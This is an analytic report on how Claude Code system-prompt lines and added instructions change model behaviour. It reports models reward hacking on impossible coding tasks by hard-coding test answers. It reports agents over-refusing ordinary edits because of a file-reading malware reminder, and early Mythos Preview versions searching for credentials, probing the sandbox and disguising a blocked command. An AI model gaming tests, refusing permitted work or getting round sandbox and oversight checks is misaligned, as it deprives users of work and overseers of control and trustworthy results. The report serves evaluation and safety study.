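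While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran more ablations with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

### What Anthropic's staff had tested

*Steering Behavior Through Prompts* quotes the same line from the source code that leaked in March, where it applied only to Anthropic's own staff. In a comment beside it, a developer wrote that the line cut output tokens by about 1.2% compared with asking the model to be concise. The developer added that it was for staff only "to measure quality impact first", so Anthropic knew the line might reduce quality.

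*Steering Behavior Through Prompts* recommends replacing adjectives with numbers because of that saving, although its own table lists the effect on quality as unknown. The later ablation suggests this was poor advice, at least for this line.

Anthropic staff also had a different prompt from outside users. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) found that the staff version told the model to run tests before reporting that work was done. For larger changes, a second agent tried to break the result, and the main agent could not overrule its verdict. Outside users had neither safeguard. If the length limit made the model less careful, these safeguards could have hidden the problem from staff. They could also explain why Anthropic's evaluations showed no problem, but only if Anthropic ran them on the staff version, and it does not say which version it used.

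### How much the 3% shows

Anthropic does not say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. For example, a score of 70% would fall to 67% if the drop were 3 percentage points, or to 67.9% if it were relative. Anthropic also does not name the evaluation or give the number of tasks, the starting score or the margin of error.

The drop appeared in only one of several evaluations, so it could be due to chance. Suppose Anthropic removed 20 harmless lines in turn and scored each version on ten evaluations. That makes 200 comparisons per model, and a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about ten of them. If the two models' random errors are independent, the probability that at least one line would look harmful on the same evaluation in both models is much lower, about one in eight. The agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is therefore decent evidence that the line lowered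 scores, and the developer's comment shows that this line was already under suspicion.

Anthropic blames the line "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not list. An ablation can easily mislead when instructions interact. In this invented example, the line and the other changes are harmless separately but harmful together:

| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
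|---|---|---|
| Without the length line | 70% | 70% |
| With the length line | 70% | 67% |

Removing the line from the released prompt would raise the score by 3 points, but so would keeping the line and removing the other changes. An experimenter who tried only one of these would blame whatever they removed. To separate the two causes, they would have to test all four combinations, with and without the line and with and without the other changes.

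### Two other faults in the same weeks

Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, and only one of them was in the system prompt.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A setting sent with each request |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | An instruction to the API |
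| Length limits | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The system prompt |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the interface appear frozen. Its evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, which it accepted in exchange for speed. Anthropic reversed the change after users disagreed with that tradeoff.

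When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. As the model worked, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

Users could easily mistake those symptoms for signs of a worse model or a bad prompt. Comparing the system prompts from before and after would not have revealed the cause of either fault. Even Anthropic took over a week to confirm the bug, partly because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions.

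The length line could not have caused the complaints from March, because Anthropic added it six days after fixing the bug. Only the first two of the three changes overlapped, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes all three as overlapping.

Anyone who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got a new model, a new prompt and a higher default effort at the same time. Any of the three could have caused a change in results. Anthropic's ablation avoids this problem because it compares prompts on the same model.

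Session logs alone could not have separated the causes. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first. Swapping Claude Code's and Codex's prompts produced a similar difference, so a reader could reasonably have suspected the prompt. But a model that thinks less, or loses its earlier reasoning, might also start editing sooner. The session files don't include the system prompt, so a reader couldn't use them to check whether it had changed.

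A user could have told the faults apart with a few experiments. Setting the effort back to high would have tested the first change. Starting a new session would have avoided the deletion bug, which only affected sessions that had been idle. If the problem remained, the user could have compared the current prompt with an older one on the same model.

### How many runs it takes to detect a small fall

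Weeks of testing can miss a real fall of 3 points because the outcome of a single run is so variable. Suppose the true success rate falls from 70% to 67%, and every run is independent. The experimenter wants to detect the fall four times in five (80% power) and to report a difference that isn't there only one time in twenty (a 5% two-sided test). The number of runs for each version of the prompt is:

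(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,750

In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% error rate and 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single run under each prompt. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small effects take many runs to detect. If Anthropic's 3% is relative, the fall is only 2.1 points, and the number of runs needed under each prompt rises to about 7,600.

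With 500 independent runs per version, an evaluation would detect the 3-point fall only about one time in six. Anthropic does not give the size of its first evaluations, but if they were about this large, they would most likely have shown no regression even if the line was harmful.

Small differences are even harder to detect with fewer tasks. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks in the current Claude Code and in a release from a year earlier. The current version solved 35 or 36 tasks in each of three runs, and the old one solved 34. This rules out a very large difference, but a drop of 3 percentage points on 45 tasks is little more than one task.

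Pairing makes the comparison more efficient. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the experimenter looks only at tasks where the outcomes differ, so tasks that both solve or both fail don't add noise. With 1,000 tasks, for example, the new line might cause 80 new failures and 50 new successes, a net loss of 30.

In that example, the outcome differs on 13% of tasks, the same as the median for Liu and Han's unchanged reruns. At that rate, an experimenter needs about 1,100 tasks, each run once per version, instead of 3,750 runs per version. Opus 5 was more consistent, with its three runs in the current Claude Code differing in only 4.4% of comparisons. If the two prompts gave different outcomes on 5% of tasks, about 430 tasks would be enough.

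Running each task several times also reduces noise, but it can't make a narrow set of tasks representative. A hundred runs of the same 45 tasks would measure the line's effect on those tasks precisely but would miss harm that occurs only in other kinds of work.

Choosing the right tasks may help most in detecting a drop. Suppose the length limit harms only long, difficult tasks, which make up 30% of an evaluation, and lowers success on them from 70% to 60%. The overall success rate would then fall by only 3 points. An experimenter who tested only the difficult tasks would need about 350 independent runs per version, less than a tenth of the number needed for the whole set. This may be why Anthropic found a drop with its broader set of evaluations but not with its original set.

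### Why a length limit might hurt coding

Anthropic does not explain why the line lowered the scores. The model may use the text it writes between tool calls to work through problems. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems". The text also stays in the conversation, where the model can use it in later steps. However, the model also has a separate reasoning stage, which the line did not mention. If wordiness were the whole explanation, Opus 4.7's scores should have dropped more than those of the less wordy Opus 4.6. The reported drop was the same for both, though rounding or chance could have hidden a difference.

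The model may also have applied the brevity instruction to the work itself, for example by reading fewer files or running fewer tests. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ suspected that the words "short and concise" were why Claude failed to reread source material. The user offered no measurements, but session logs could provide them.

The limit on final replies could have removed information that the evaluation scored. That would matter in a test of code review, where the reply contains the findings, but much less in a test that only runs the finished code.

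Conflicting instructions could also have contributed. In July, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) described requests in which the system prompt, skills and user contradicted each other about comments and documentation. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully first. A strict word limit could conflict with any instruction to explain or report something, which would fit Anthropic's remark about other prompt changes.

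Testing the two limits separately would help identify the cause. If only the 25-word limit lowered the score, the loss of working text would become a more plausible explanation. If only the 100-word limit did, the cause would more likely be information missing from the final reply.

### Anthropic's promised controls

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More of Anthropic's staff will use the public version of Claude Code. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model. Under that rule, the line introduced with Opus 4.7 would not have affected Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6.

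These measures address the right problems, but Anthropic has not committed to a minimum number of runs or to publishing the results. Testing every line would also be expensive. For a 50-line prompt, running 1,100 tasks on the original and on each of the 50 versions with one line removed would take about 56,000 runs per model. Removing lines in groups would be cheaper, but the effects of a helpful line and a harmful one in the same group could cancel out.

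The missing numbers also matter for later claims. Anthropic reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" after cutting the prompt by 80% for newer models. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but a loss of a point or two could have gone undetected, as the length line's effect did before its release.

One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked Anthropic to notify users whenever the prompt changes. Anthropic also did not promise this, though it offered to explain product decisions on X and GitHub. Anyone who needs to know about every change still has to record the prompt or follow a third-party change history such as Piebald's.

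### Whether the limit came back

The staff-only limits that Barbaste and colleagues reported in July 2026 were the same 25 and 100 words, but they came from the March leak, which predates the line's public release. The report is therefore not evidence that Anthropic restored the limits after April.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions about verbosity remained after the removal. The user had written a script to counteract five suspected faults, and InfoQ treats the improvement as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. That conclusion is too strong, because the script targeted all five faults at once and the user does not appear to have run a controlled comparison.

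The claim may still be partly true. Piebald's list for version 2.1.186, from 22 June, includes a 16-token instruction to give short and concise responses. The instruction is too short to contain both numerical limits, and the list does not show which users or models receive it. Anthropic could have removed the numbers and kept a general request for brevity. None of these sources shows that the numerical limits returned.

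Other agents still set numeric length limits. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe's prompt sets a limit of 150 words for most tasks. OpenCode still has its four-line limit, except in its prompt for Claude models. The April result comes from two Claude models in one harness, so it can't show whether these limits do harm.

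## Safety tests with and without an added instruction

The line about length lowered one of Claude Code's coding scores by about 3%. Instructions about safety can have much larger effects. Anthropic has published several results with and without such instructions in its system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that it issues with new models.

In one test, Anthropic gives the model coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often the model cheats. In another, Anthropic asks Claude Code for help with malware and other harmful software, and also checks that the model still helps with legitimate security work.

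### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Reward hacking means earning the score for a task without doing what the user wanted. For example, a model asked to write a sorting function might copy the expected answers from the tests and return those. In Anthropic's impossible-task test, the model can pass only by reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the model works as an agent and can keep trying until it gives up or hacks.

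In an invented example, one test requires `price(10)` to return 12, and another requires the same call to return 15. An honest agent would report the contradiction, but a dishonest one could pass both tests by writing a function that counts its calls and changes its answer on the second.

Anthropic runs the test once with minimal instructions and once with an added instruction against hacking. In the added text, Anthropic asks for a general solution, tells the model to report an unreasonable task or incorrect tests, and writes, "Do not hard code any test cases." Anthropic doesn't say whether this text goes in the system prompt. Phrases such as "please tell me" sound more like a user's message, so the results show what an explicit instruction can do, wherever it is placed.

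The Opus 4.5 card gives rates for four models. *Claude Code*, a page of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives three more.

| Model | Hacked, minimal instructions | Hacked, with the instruction | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | 36% |
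| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |

The last three rows are less certain because they come from second-hand notes. Those notes are inconsistent about another test, where Mythos Preview's rate of destructive actions is about 15% in the text but 18 to 25% in a caption. The impossible-task figures in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card were also wrong from May 2025 until Anthropic (2025) corrected them in September, so early copies contain the wrong numbers.

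The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no section on testing the model with and without an instruction against hacking. It does list tests of related faults, such as reporting flawed results uncritically and investigating lazily, but these don't measure the instruction's effect.

### How much of the fall could be chance

Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts behind these rates, but the rates themselves offer a clue. All 14 match a whole number out of 40, once 22.5% and 52.5% are rounded up to 23% and 53%. If there were 40 attempts with each version, Opus 4.5 hacked 22 times without the instruction and 14 times with it. The margin of error on that difference would be:

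1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.21

The measured difference is 0.20, which chance could barely explain. On the same assumption, only the drops for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 are clearly too large to be due to chance. Opus 4.6 would have gone from 18 hacks to 15, which could easily happen with no change in the instructions.

With the instruction, the hacking rate fell for all seven models, from an average of 49% to 30%. If the instruction had no effect, there would be less than a 1% chance of all seven rates falling. The instruction almost certainly reduces hacking on these tasks, although its effect on any one model is uncertain.

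Anthropic concludes in the Opus 4.5 card that Opus 4.5 was less responsive to instructions than Sonnet 4.5. The two models hacked about equally often with minimal instructions, but with the added instruction Opus 4.5 still hacked 35% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 20%. Anthropic could be right, but with 40 attempts each, a gap of 15 points would be within the margin of error.

### What the instruction changes

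Some of the fall may come from telling the model what the user wants. Anthropic added such an explicit instruction because many of the tasks are, in its words, "extremely under-specified". A model with only minimal instructions might treat passing the tests as the only goal, but it can't reasonably do so once the user has ruled out hard-coded answers. The hacks that remain are more worrying because they occur despite a clear prohibition and an invitation to report the problem.

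The ban on hacking and the invitation to report a bad task could also have different effects. A model may hack because it has no acceptable way to stop, in which case the invitation would help more than the ban. Anthropic tested the two together. Testing them separately, as with the two halves of the length limit, would show which one reduces hacking.

Training can change how often a model hacks without any added text. The Opus 4.5 card also has results on difficult but solvable coding problems, which Anthropic chose because earlier models often hacked them. According to a classifier, Opus 4.1 hacked 14% of these and Opus 4.5 hacked none. But the problems came from Anthropic's own training set, and Opus 4.5 still hacked more than half the time on the less familiar impossible tasks when given minimal instructions.

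Instructions can also be part of training. Since Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, Anthropic has used "inoculation prompting" in many of its coding exercises for training, telling the model that hacking is acceptable in that exercise. This is meant to stop a model that learns to hack there from picking up broader bad behaviour. A model's response to a later ban on hacking may therefore depend on the prompts it saw in training, so the effects of prompt and training are hard to separate completely.

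An instruction to report infeasible tasks could also make a model give up on hard tasks that it could have solved. Anthropic does not report how often the model solves such tasks with and without the instruction. A team that adds a similar rule to its CLAUDE.md should check how often the agent declares ordinary work impossible.

The effect may not carry over to other kinds of work. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the same notes, gives results for impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. The instruction cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). The increase may be due to chance, but it is still a good reason to test an instruction on the model and type of task it is meant for.

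### Harmful requests in Claude Code

Anthropic's malicious-use tests measure both refusals of harmful requests and success on legitimate ones, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes three groups of requests. Overt requests are plainly harmful, such as asking for a script that encrypts files and demands payment. Covert requests look ordinary but involve a malicious file, such as asking to improve the error handling in `App.jsx` when that file contains malware. Dual-use requests involve a similar file but have a defensive purpose, such as asking for a report on what the malware does.

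Anthropic first ran the tests without special measures. It then added two measures that Claude Code used in production. One was a system prompt with extra instructions about recognising defensive work and not improving malicious code. The other was a note, attached to the result each time the model read a file, that reminded it to consider whether the file was malicious.

| Group | Sonnet 4.5 without | Sonnet 4.5 with both | Sonnet 4 without | Sonnet 4 with both |
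|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt requests refused | 95.6% | 100% | 80.0% | 98.9% |
| Covert requests refused | 52.4% | 96.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Dual-use requests completed | 87.0% | 91.6% | 54.3% | 79.3% |

The largest change is in Sonnet 4.5's refusals of covert requests. With no special measures, it helped with nearly half of them and refused less often than the older Sonnet 4. With the added text, both models refused at about the same rate. This makes sense because a covert request doesn't reveal the harm. The model has to notice it in the file, and the reminder arrives with the file's contents.

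Both models completed more dual-use requests with the added text, so it didn't simply make them more cautious. Without it, Sonnet 4 had refused or failed almost half of these requests. The extra instructions about defensive work probably helped the model tell an analyst from an attacker.

Anthropic added the prompt and the reminder together, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed. Anthropic also doesn't say in the card what the model received in the first run. It could have been Claude Code's usual prompt without the extra instructions, or no Claude Code prompt at all. If the whole prompt was missing, some of the 44-point gain on covert requests could come from instructions unrelated to malware.

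### The same comparison with a new set of requests

Anthropic used a different test for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The test had 49 malicious requests, including requests for malware, denial-of-service attacks and spying software, and 61 legitimate ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times. The Opus 4.5 card again gives results with and without the two measures.

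| Model | Malicious refused, without | Malicious refused, with both | Legitimate completed, without | Legitimate completed, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.2% | 84.3% | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 96.7% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 97.4% | 93.1% | 96.5% |

With the added text, refusals rose by 20 to 36 percentage points, and none of the models became less helpful with legitimate requests. Opus 4.5 helped with about 109 of 490 malicious runs without the text and 13 with it, a fall of 88%. The fall was similar for Haiku 4.5 (89%) and Sonnet 4.5 (87%), and smaller for Opus 4.1 (70%).

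These tests are some of the best evidence that hidden text can change which limits an agent follows. The effect is far larger than the difference between harnesses in Liu and Han's coding tests, and it appears in four models. Training also matters a lot. Without the added text, Opus 4.5's refusal rate on the malicious requests was 30 percentage points higher than Opus 4.1's.

In the card, Anthropic mentions a decrease in Opus 4.5's success on legitimate requests, amounting to around ten extra refusals in 610 runs. This must be a comparison with another model, because Opus 4.5's success rose from 93.1% to 96.5% when Anthropic added the prompt and reminder. The other model is probably Sonnet 4.5, since the 1.7-point gap between the two equals about ten runs.

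These results also suggest what a developer may lose by leaving out Claude Code's prompt, as t3code did by accident. Opus 4.5 would still have refused most of the malicious requests but helped with several times as many. The size of the increase depends on whether the harness still sent the reminder, whose effect Anthropic didn't test separately.

### Results that can't be compared

Without special measures, Sonnet 4.5 refused 95.6% of overt requests in its own card, but only 63.1% of malicious requests in the Opus 4.5 card two months later. The requests were different, so the lower rate isn't a decline. In another test, with 150 malicious coding requests and a general set of coding tools, Opus 4.5 refused every one. Those requests were different too, so this result doesn't show that Claude Code's tools caused the lower 77.8%.

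The notes on the Mythos Preview card can also mislead readers, because they list three models in one table although only one of the models received the reminder.

| Model | File-reading reminder | Malicious refused | Legitimate completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 96.7% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 80.9% | 97.5% |

The table can't show whether the reminder lowers refusals, because no model appears both with and without it. The model that had the reminder did refuse the least, but the difference could come from the model itself. Mythos Preview can fairly be compared with Opus 4.6, and it does 13 points better on refusals. According to *Claude Code*, the improvement includes newly added requests to create ransomware, which earlier models had handled poorly.

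By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the comparison. For Opus 5, it ran 61 malicious and 61 legitimate requests ten times each, with the Claude Code prompt in every run and without any extra safeguards a released product might have.

| Model, with the Claude Code prompt | Malicious refused | Legitimate completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
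| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |

Opus 5's 89% is lower than the 97.4% that Opus 4.5 reached with both measures, but the newer test has 12 more malicious requests, and Anthropic doesn't mention the reminder. The newer results also don't show how much the prompt added, so Opus 5's refusal rate without it could be close to 89% or far lower.

The tests do show that models with the same harness and its default prompt can differ in how they balance refusing malicious requests against completing legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the malicious requests than the other three models but failed about 8% of the legitimate ones, while the others failed almost none. Anthropic found the same pattern when it compared Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, and described it as a higher rate of over-refusal, or refusal of legitimate requests. The models may have received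 different prompt text, since Anthropic has shortened the prompt for some models. If the text was the same, the difference in behavior comes from training.

### When the reminder stopped harmless work

In April 2026, users reported that the file-reading reminder was stopping agents from editing ordinary code. A Hacker News thread, *Regression*, links to a GitHub issue about subagents that refused to work because of a "malware reminder on every read". The person who posted it had been using Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, to write code in an employer's repository.

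The poster described the same sequence each time. The agent read a file, and the service attached an instruction to check it for malware. The agent checked the file and concluded that it was harmless. It then took the instruction to mean that it was not allowed to extend or write any code, so it stopped, and the employer still had to pay for the session.

If this account is right, the agent recognised the file correctly but misunderstood what to do next, so a better malware detector wouldn't have helped. The title and the poster's comments also suggest that Anthropic had fixed the problem before and that it had come back.

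The thread is not a controlled test, and it doesn't give the number of sessions, the share that failed or the results without the reminder. At least one other commenter reported the problem and said it went away after they told Claude the code wasn't malware. This fits the poster's explanation, because a user's statement could settle what the reminder left unclear. This workaround is less useful for a subagent, which may have nobody to ask.

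Other commenters objected to the cost, because every copy of the reminder stays in the conversation. If the reminder were 60 tokens long, a session with 50 file reads would accumulate 3,000 tokens of reminders, plus any analysis the model wrote in response. One commenter compared it to an insurance policy that users pay for and that protects Anthropic. Another suggested running the check separately and removing it from the conversation if the file was harmless. This would avoid leaving a prohibition in the context, though Anthropic would still have to run the extra step.

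One participant suggested deleting the reminder from the program file or filtering it out with a proxy, which could work for Claude Code on a user's own machine. Another pointed out that users of Managed Agents can't simply substitute another harness.

### One sentence with two meanings

A small ambiguity can cause this kind of failure. In an invented example, the reminder reads, "Consider whether this file is malware. You may analyse it, but you must refuse to improve the code." Most people would take the second sentence to apply only if the file is malware, but read literally, it applies to every file.

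| Task | If the ban covers only malware | If the ban covers every file |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a malicious file | Refuse | Refuse |
| Write a report on a malicious file | Help | Help |
| Improve a harmless file | Help | Refuse |

The two readings lead to different behaviour only in the last row, which is by far the most common situation for a coding agent. The tests in the Sonnet 4.5 card cover only the first two rows. The legitimate requests in those tests were all for defensive work on files like the malicious ones, so a model that refused to edit any file could have scored well. The later tests include harmless requests, but Anthropic's published examples all concern security, such as scanning a network. It is unclear whether any of the later tests involves reading an ordinary file and changing it.

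This also explains how a safeguard could fail when only the model changes. One model might infer the reminder's intended meaning from context, while its successor might follow the sentence more literally, or give more weight to the word "must", and start refusing. The scores on malicious requests might even improve.

In Anthropic's tests, models given the same measures still over-refused at very different rates. With both the prompt and the reminder, Sonnet 4.5 completed 92% of the dual-use requests in its card, while Sonnet 4 completed 79%. None of these tests included the refusals that users reported in April, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

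Another possible cause is a mismatch between the model and the reminder. According to the notes on the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested some models with the reminder and others without it. If its products made the same distinction, a new model could have received a reminder that nobody had tested with that model. Recording the requests for two models would show whether both received the reminder.

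The reported fault should be much easier to measure than the effect of the length line. A user with a reverse proxy could ask for small edits to harmless files and remove the reminder in half of the sessions. The earlier script would have to remove every copy of the reminder from the `messages` field. If refusals rose from almost none to 10%, about 80 edits with the reminder and 80 without it would usually be enough to detect the increase, whereas detecting the length line's effect would take thousands.

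The wording is also easy to fix. An instruction such as "If the file is malware, do not improve it. Otherwise, carry on with the user's task" has only one plausible reading. The new wording would need both tests again, because clarifying what to do with harmless files could also make a model less likely to identify malicious ones.

### Two results from chat

Chat tests give less direct evidence about coding agents, because the model answers questions instead of editing files. They are useful here because Anthropic still publishes results with and without the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai. The Opus 5 card compares that service with the API, where the model had no system prompt.

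On single harmful requests in seven languages, Opus 5 gave a harmful answer 3.7% of the time through the bare API and 1.5% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt. It refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects 0.09% of the time without the prompt and 0.47% with it. The prompt seems to have prevented more than half of the harmful answers and made refusals of harmless requests about five times as common, though still rare.

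In claude.ai, Opus 5 always thinks before it answers, while the API figures combine runs with and without thinking, so part of the difference could come from the thinking.

In long conversations, the prompt helped with some subjects more than others.

| Subject of the conversation | Appropriate throughout, no system prompt | Appropriate throughout, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
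| Child safety | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Election integrity | 91% (± 4) | 91% (± 5) |

Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic found particular faults in the model's answers about self-harm, so it used the system prompt to instruct the model not to name methods and to keep its answers short where appropriate. Anthropic also used the prompt to address faults it had found in the child-safety tests. It describes no such changes for the election scenarios, where the rate stayed the same. This pattern suggests that a prompt works best against faults its author has already seen and described. Thinking more before answering would probably have helped with all three subjects, so it can't easily explain the pattern.

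Anthropic recommends that developers who use the API add comparable safeguards. A developer who tries Opus 5 in claude.ai and then builds a product on the API gets the same model without the extra instructions.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, another study of chat models, system prompts also reduced unwanted behaviours without removing them.

### How far a lower rate goes

Even with the instruction against hacking, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview cheated on 20% of impossible tasks. At that rate, an agent has a 67% chance of cheating at least once in five such tasks, if the failures are independent. The instruction still saves time for a developer who reviews every change, because there are fewer hacks to catch, but it isn't enough if nobody reviews the changes.

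A team can check for hacking without relying on the instruction by running a second set of tests that the agent can't read. Anthropic does this and counts the solutions that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. Making the visible tests read-only prevents the agent from editing them, though the agent could still hard-code the answers.

Warnings have failed in more serious cases too. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, early versions of the model searched the computer's running processes for credentials and ways around the sandbox, sometimes after Claude Code had explicitly warned them not to. In another case, an early version tried to disguise a command that auto mode had blocked, and auto mode caught the disguised version too. A block like this can also fail, but it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

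Someone making a malicious request may want the safeguard to fail and can try again. Even with the prompt and the reminder, Opus 4.5 helped in 13 of 490 runs (2.7%). If every request had that same chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once. This may be one reason Anthropic also monitors Claude Code for malicious use and acts against accounts.

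Anthropic ran each request ten times, so one request could instead account for ten of the 13 failures. Most attackers would then gain nothing by trying again, but anyone who made that request would get help every time. The first pattern calls for limits on repeated attempts, and the second for a fix to one gap in the model's training or instructions. Anthropic could show which pattern is closer to the truth by publishing the number of failures for each request.

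## Whether agents keep to the prompt when other text conflicts with it

In Anthropic's malicious-use tests, the system prompt prohibited what the user asked for. Instructions also conflict in ordinary work, because the text in a request comes from several sources. Model developers intend a fixed order of authority, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output.

The order of priority depends on who wrote the text. The system prompt comes from the company that built the agent, while a web page or downloaded file could come from anyone, so the model should treat instructions in it as information rather than follow them. The roles in the API only label the text, so the model has to learn in training what they mean. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) traces this approach to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024). It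 also cites later work that found that models don't reliably follow this order and respond more to claims of authority or expertise than to formal rank.

Instruction files arrive with the user role, so in theory they rank below the system prompt.

### A commit that nobody asked for

Suppose the system prompt includes "Never commit changes unless the user asks", and the project's CLAUDE.md includes "Commit after every completed change." The user types "fix the login bug" and doesn't mention commits. The agent fixes the bug and has to decide whether to commit.

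If the model sees the file as separate from the user, the system prompt takes precedence and the agent leaves the change uncommitted. But the file arrived in a user message, and the user may well have written it, so the model could reasonably take it as a standing request. That would meet the condition "unless the user asks", so the file and the system prompt would not conflict, and the agent should commit.

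The order of authority doesn't determine whether the file counts as the user asking. The case for counting it is weaker if the user has just downloaded the project from a stranger. A developer could remove the ambiguity by writing "unless the user or a project instruction file asks". Without that wording, the agent can finish the fix and then ask the user.

### Which instruction wins

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on this example in *OctoBench*, a benchmark of instruction-following in coding agents. They wrote 32 tasks, each with one contradiction between two sources. A judge model read the record of each session and decided which source the agent had followed. The averages below are across eight models.

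| Conflict | Average result | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user | System prompt followed in 50% of cases | 36–60% |
| System prompt against project file | System prompt followed in 76% | 61–94% |
| User against project file | User followed in 82% | 67–96% |

The models usually followed the system prompt over the project file, so on these figures the agent would more likely leave the login fix uncommitted. The evidence is thin, though, because the percentages in the second row fit only about 18 runs per model, probably six tasks run three times each. The contradictions were also direct, meaning the system prompt's instructions had no exception that the project file might satisfy.

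When the system prompt and the user conflicted, models followed the system prompt no more often than the user, although it should take priority. How often they followed it depended heavily on the rule. When the system prompt banned `git reset --hard`, a command that can destroy work, and the user asked for it, six of the eight models refused every time. ChatGLM-4.6 never refused, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 refused a quarter of the time. When the system prompt limited replies to 300 words and the user wanted detail, no model kept to the limit in more than two-thirds of cases.

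Part of this may be good judgement. In one scenario the system prompt required English, but the user wrote that they could only understand Chinese. Sonnet 4.5 kept to English, which follows the order of authority but doesn't help the user. The refusals to run the Git command may also be partly due to training, since Ding and colleagues don't report any runs without the ban.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) found a different result for project files. It placed contradictory rules in two sources, then swapped them so that neither source always had the more attractive rule. Across nine models, system prompts, project files and user messages tied exactly for first place, followed by tool descriptions and then skills. On this evidence, the model in the commit example is as likely to follow the project file as the system prompt.

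Neither study is conclusive, because they used different rules and models, and Huang and colleagues tested only four pairs of rules. Only six of their nine models individually showed the overall order. Their result still counts against the simple theory that a model follows whatever text comes last, because the user's message comes last and only tied.

McMillan tested how Claude Code responds when two instruction files conflict. CLAUDE.md told the agent to start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, and in some sessions AGENTS.md told it not to put ordinary comments inside functions. The conflict made no detectable difference, as the agent added the marker to 64% of functions whether or not AGENTS.md included that rule. The model may have read the specific rule as an exception to the general one, as it might with the to-do list contradiction that Mason found in Claude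 Code's prompt.

General studies cover conflicts that these coding tests leave out. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) has 2,688 scenarios, some where the user contradicts the system prompt and others where a tool result contradicts the user. It found that current models handle such conflicts unevenly. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) adds contradictory style rules of different ranks to short programming problems. A program can check which style the code follows, so no judge model is needed.

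### Following one rule and following all of them

An agent can also break a rule that nothing contradicts. The main part of OctoBench has 217 tasks for Claude Code, Kilo and Droid whose instructions are all compatible. Ding and colleagues recorded the requests through a proxy so they could also check rules in reminders and tool definitions. They used GPT-5.1 to write yes-or-no checks for each task, about 33 on average, and three judge models scored them.

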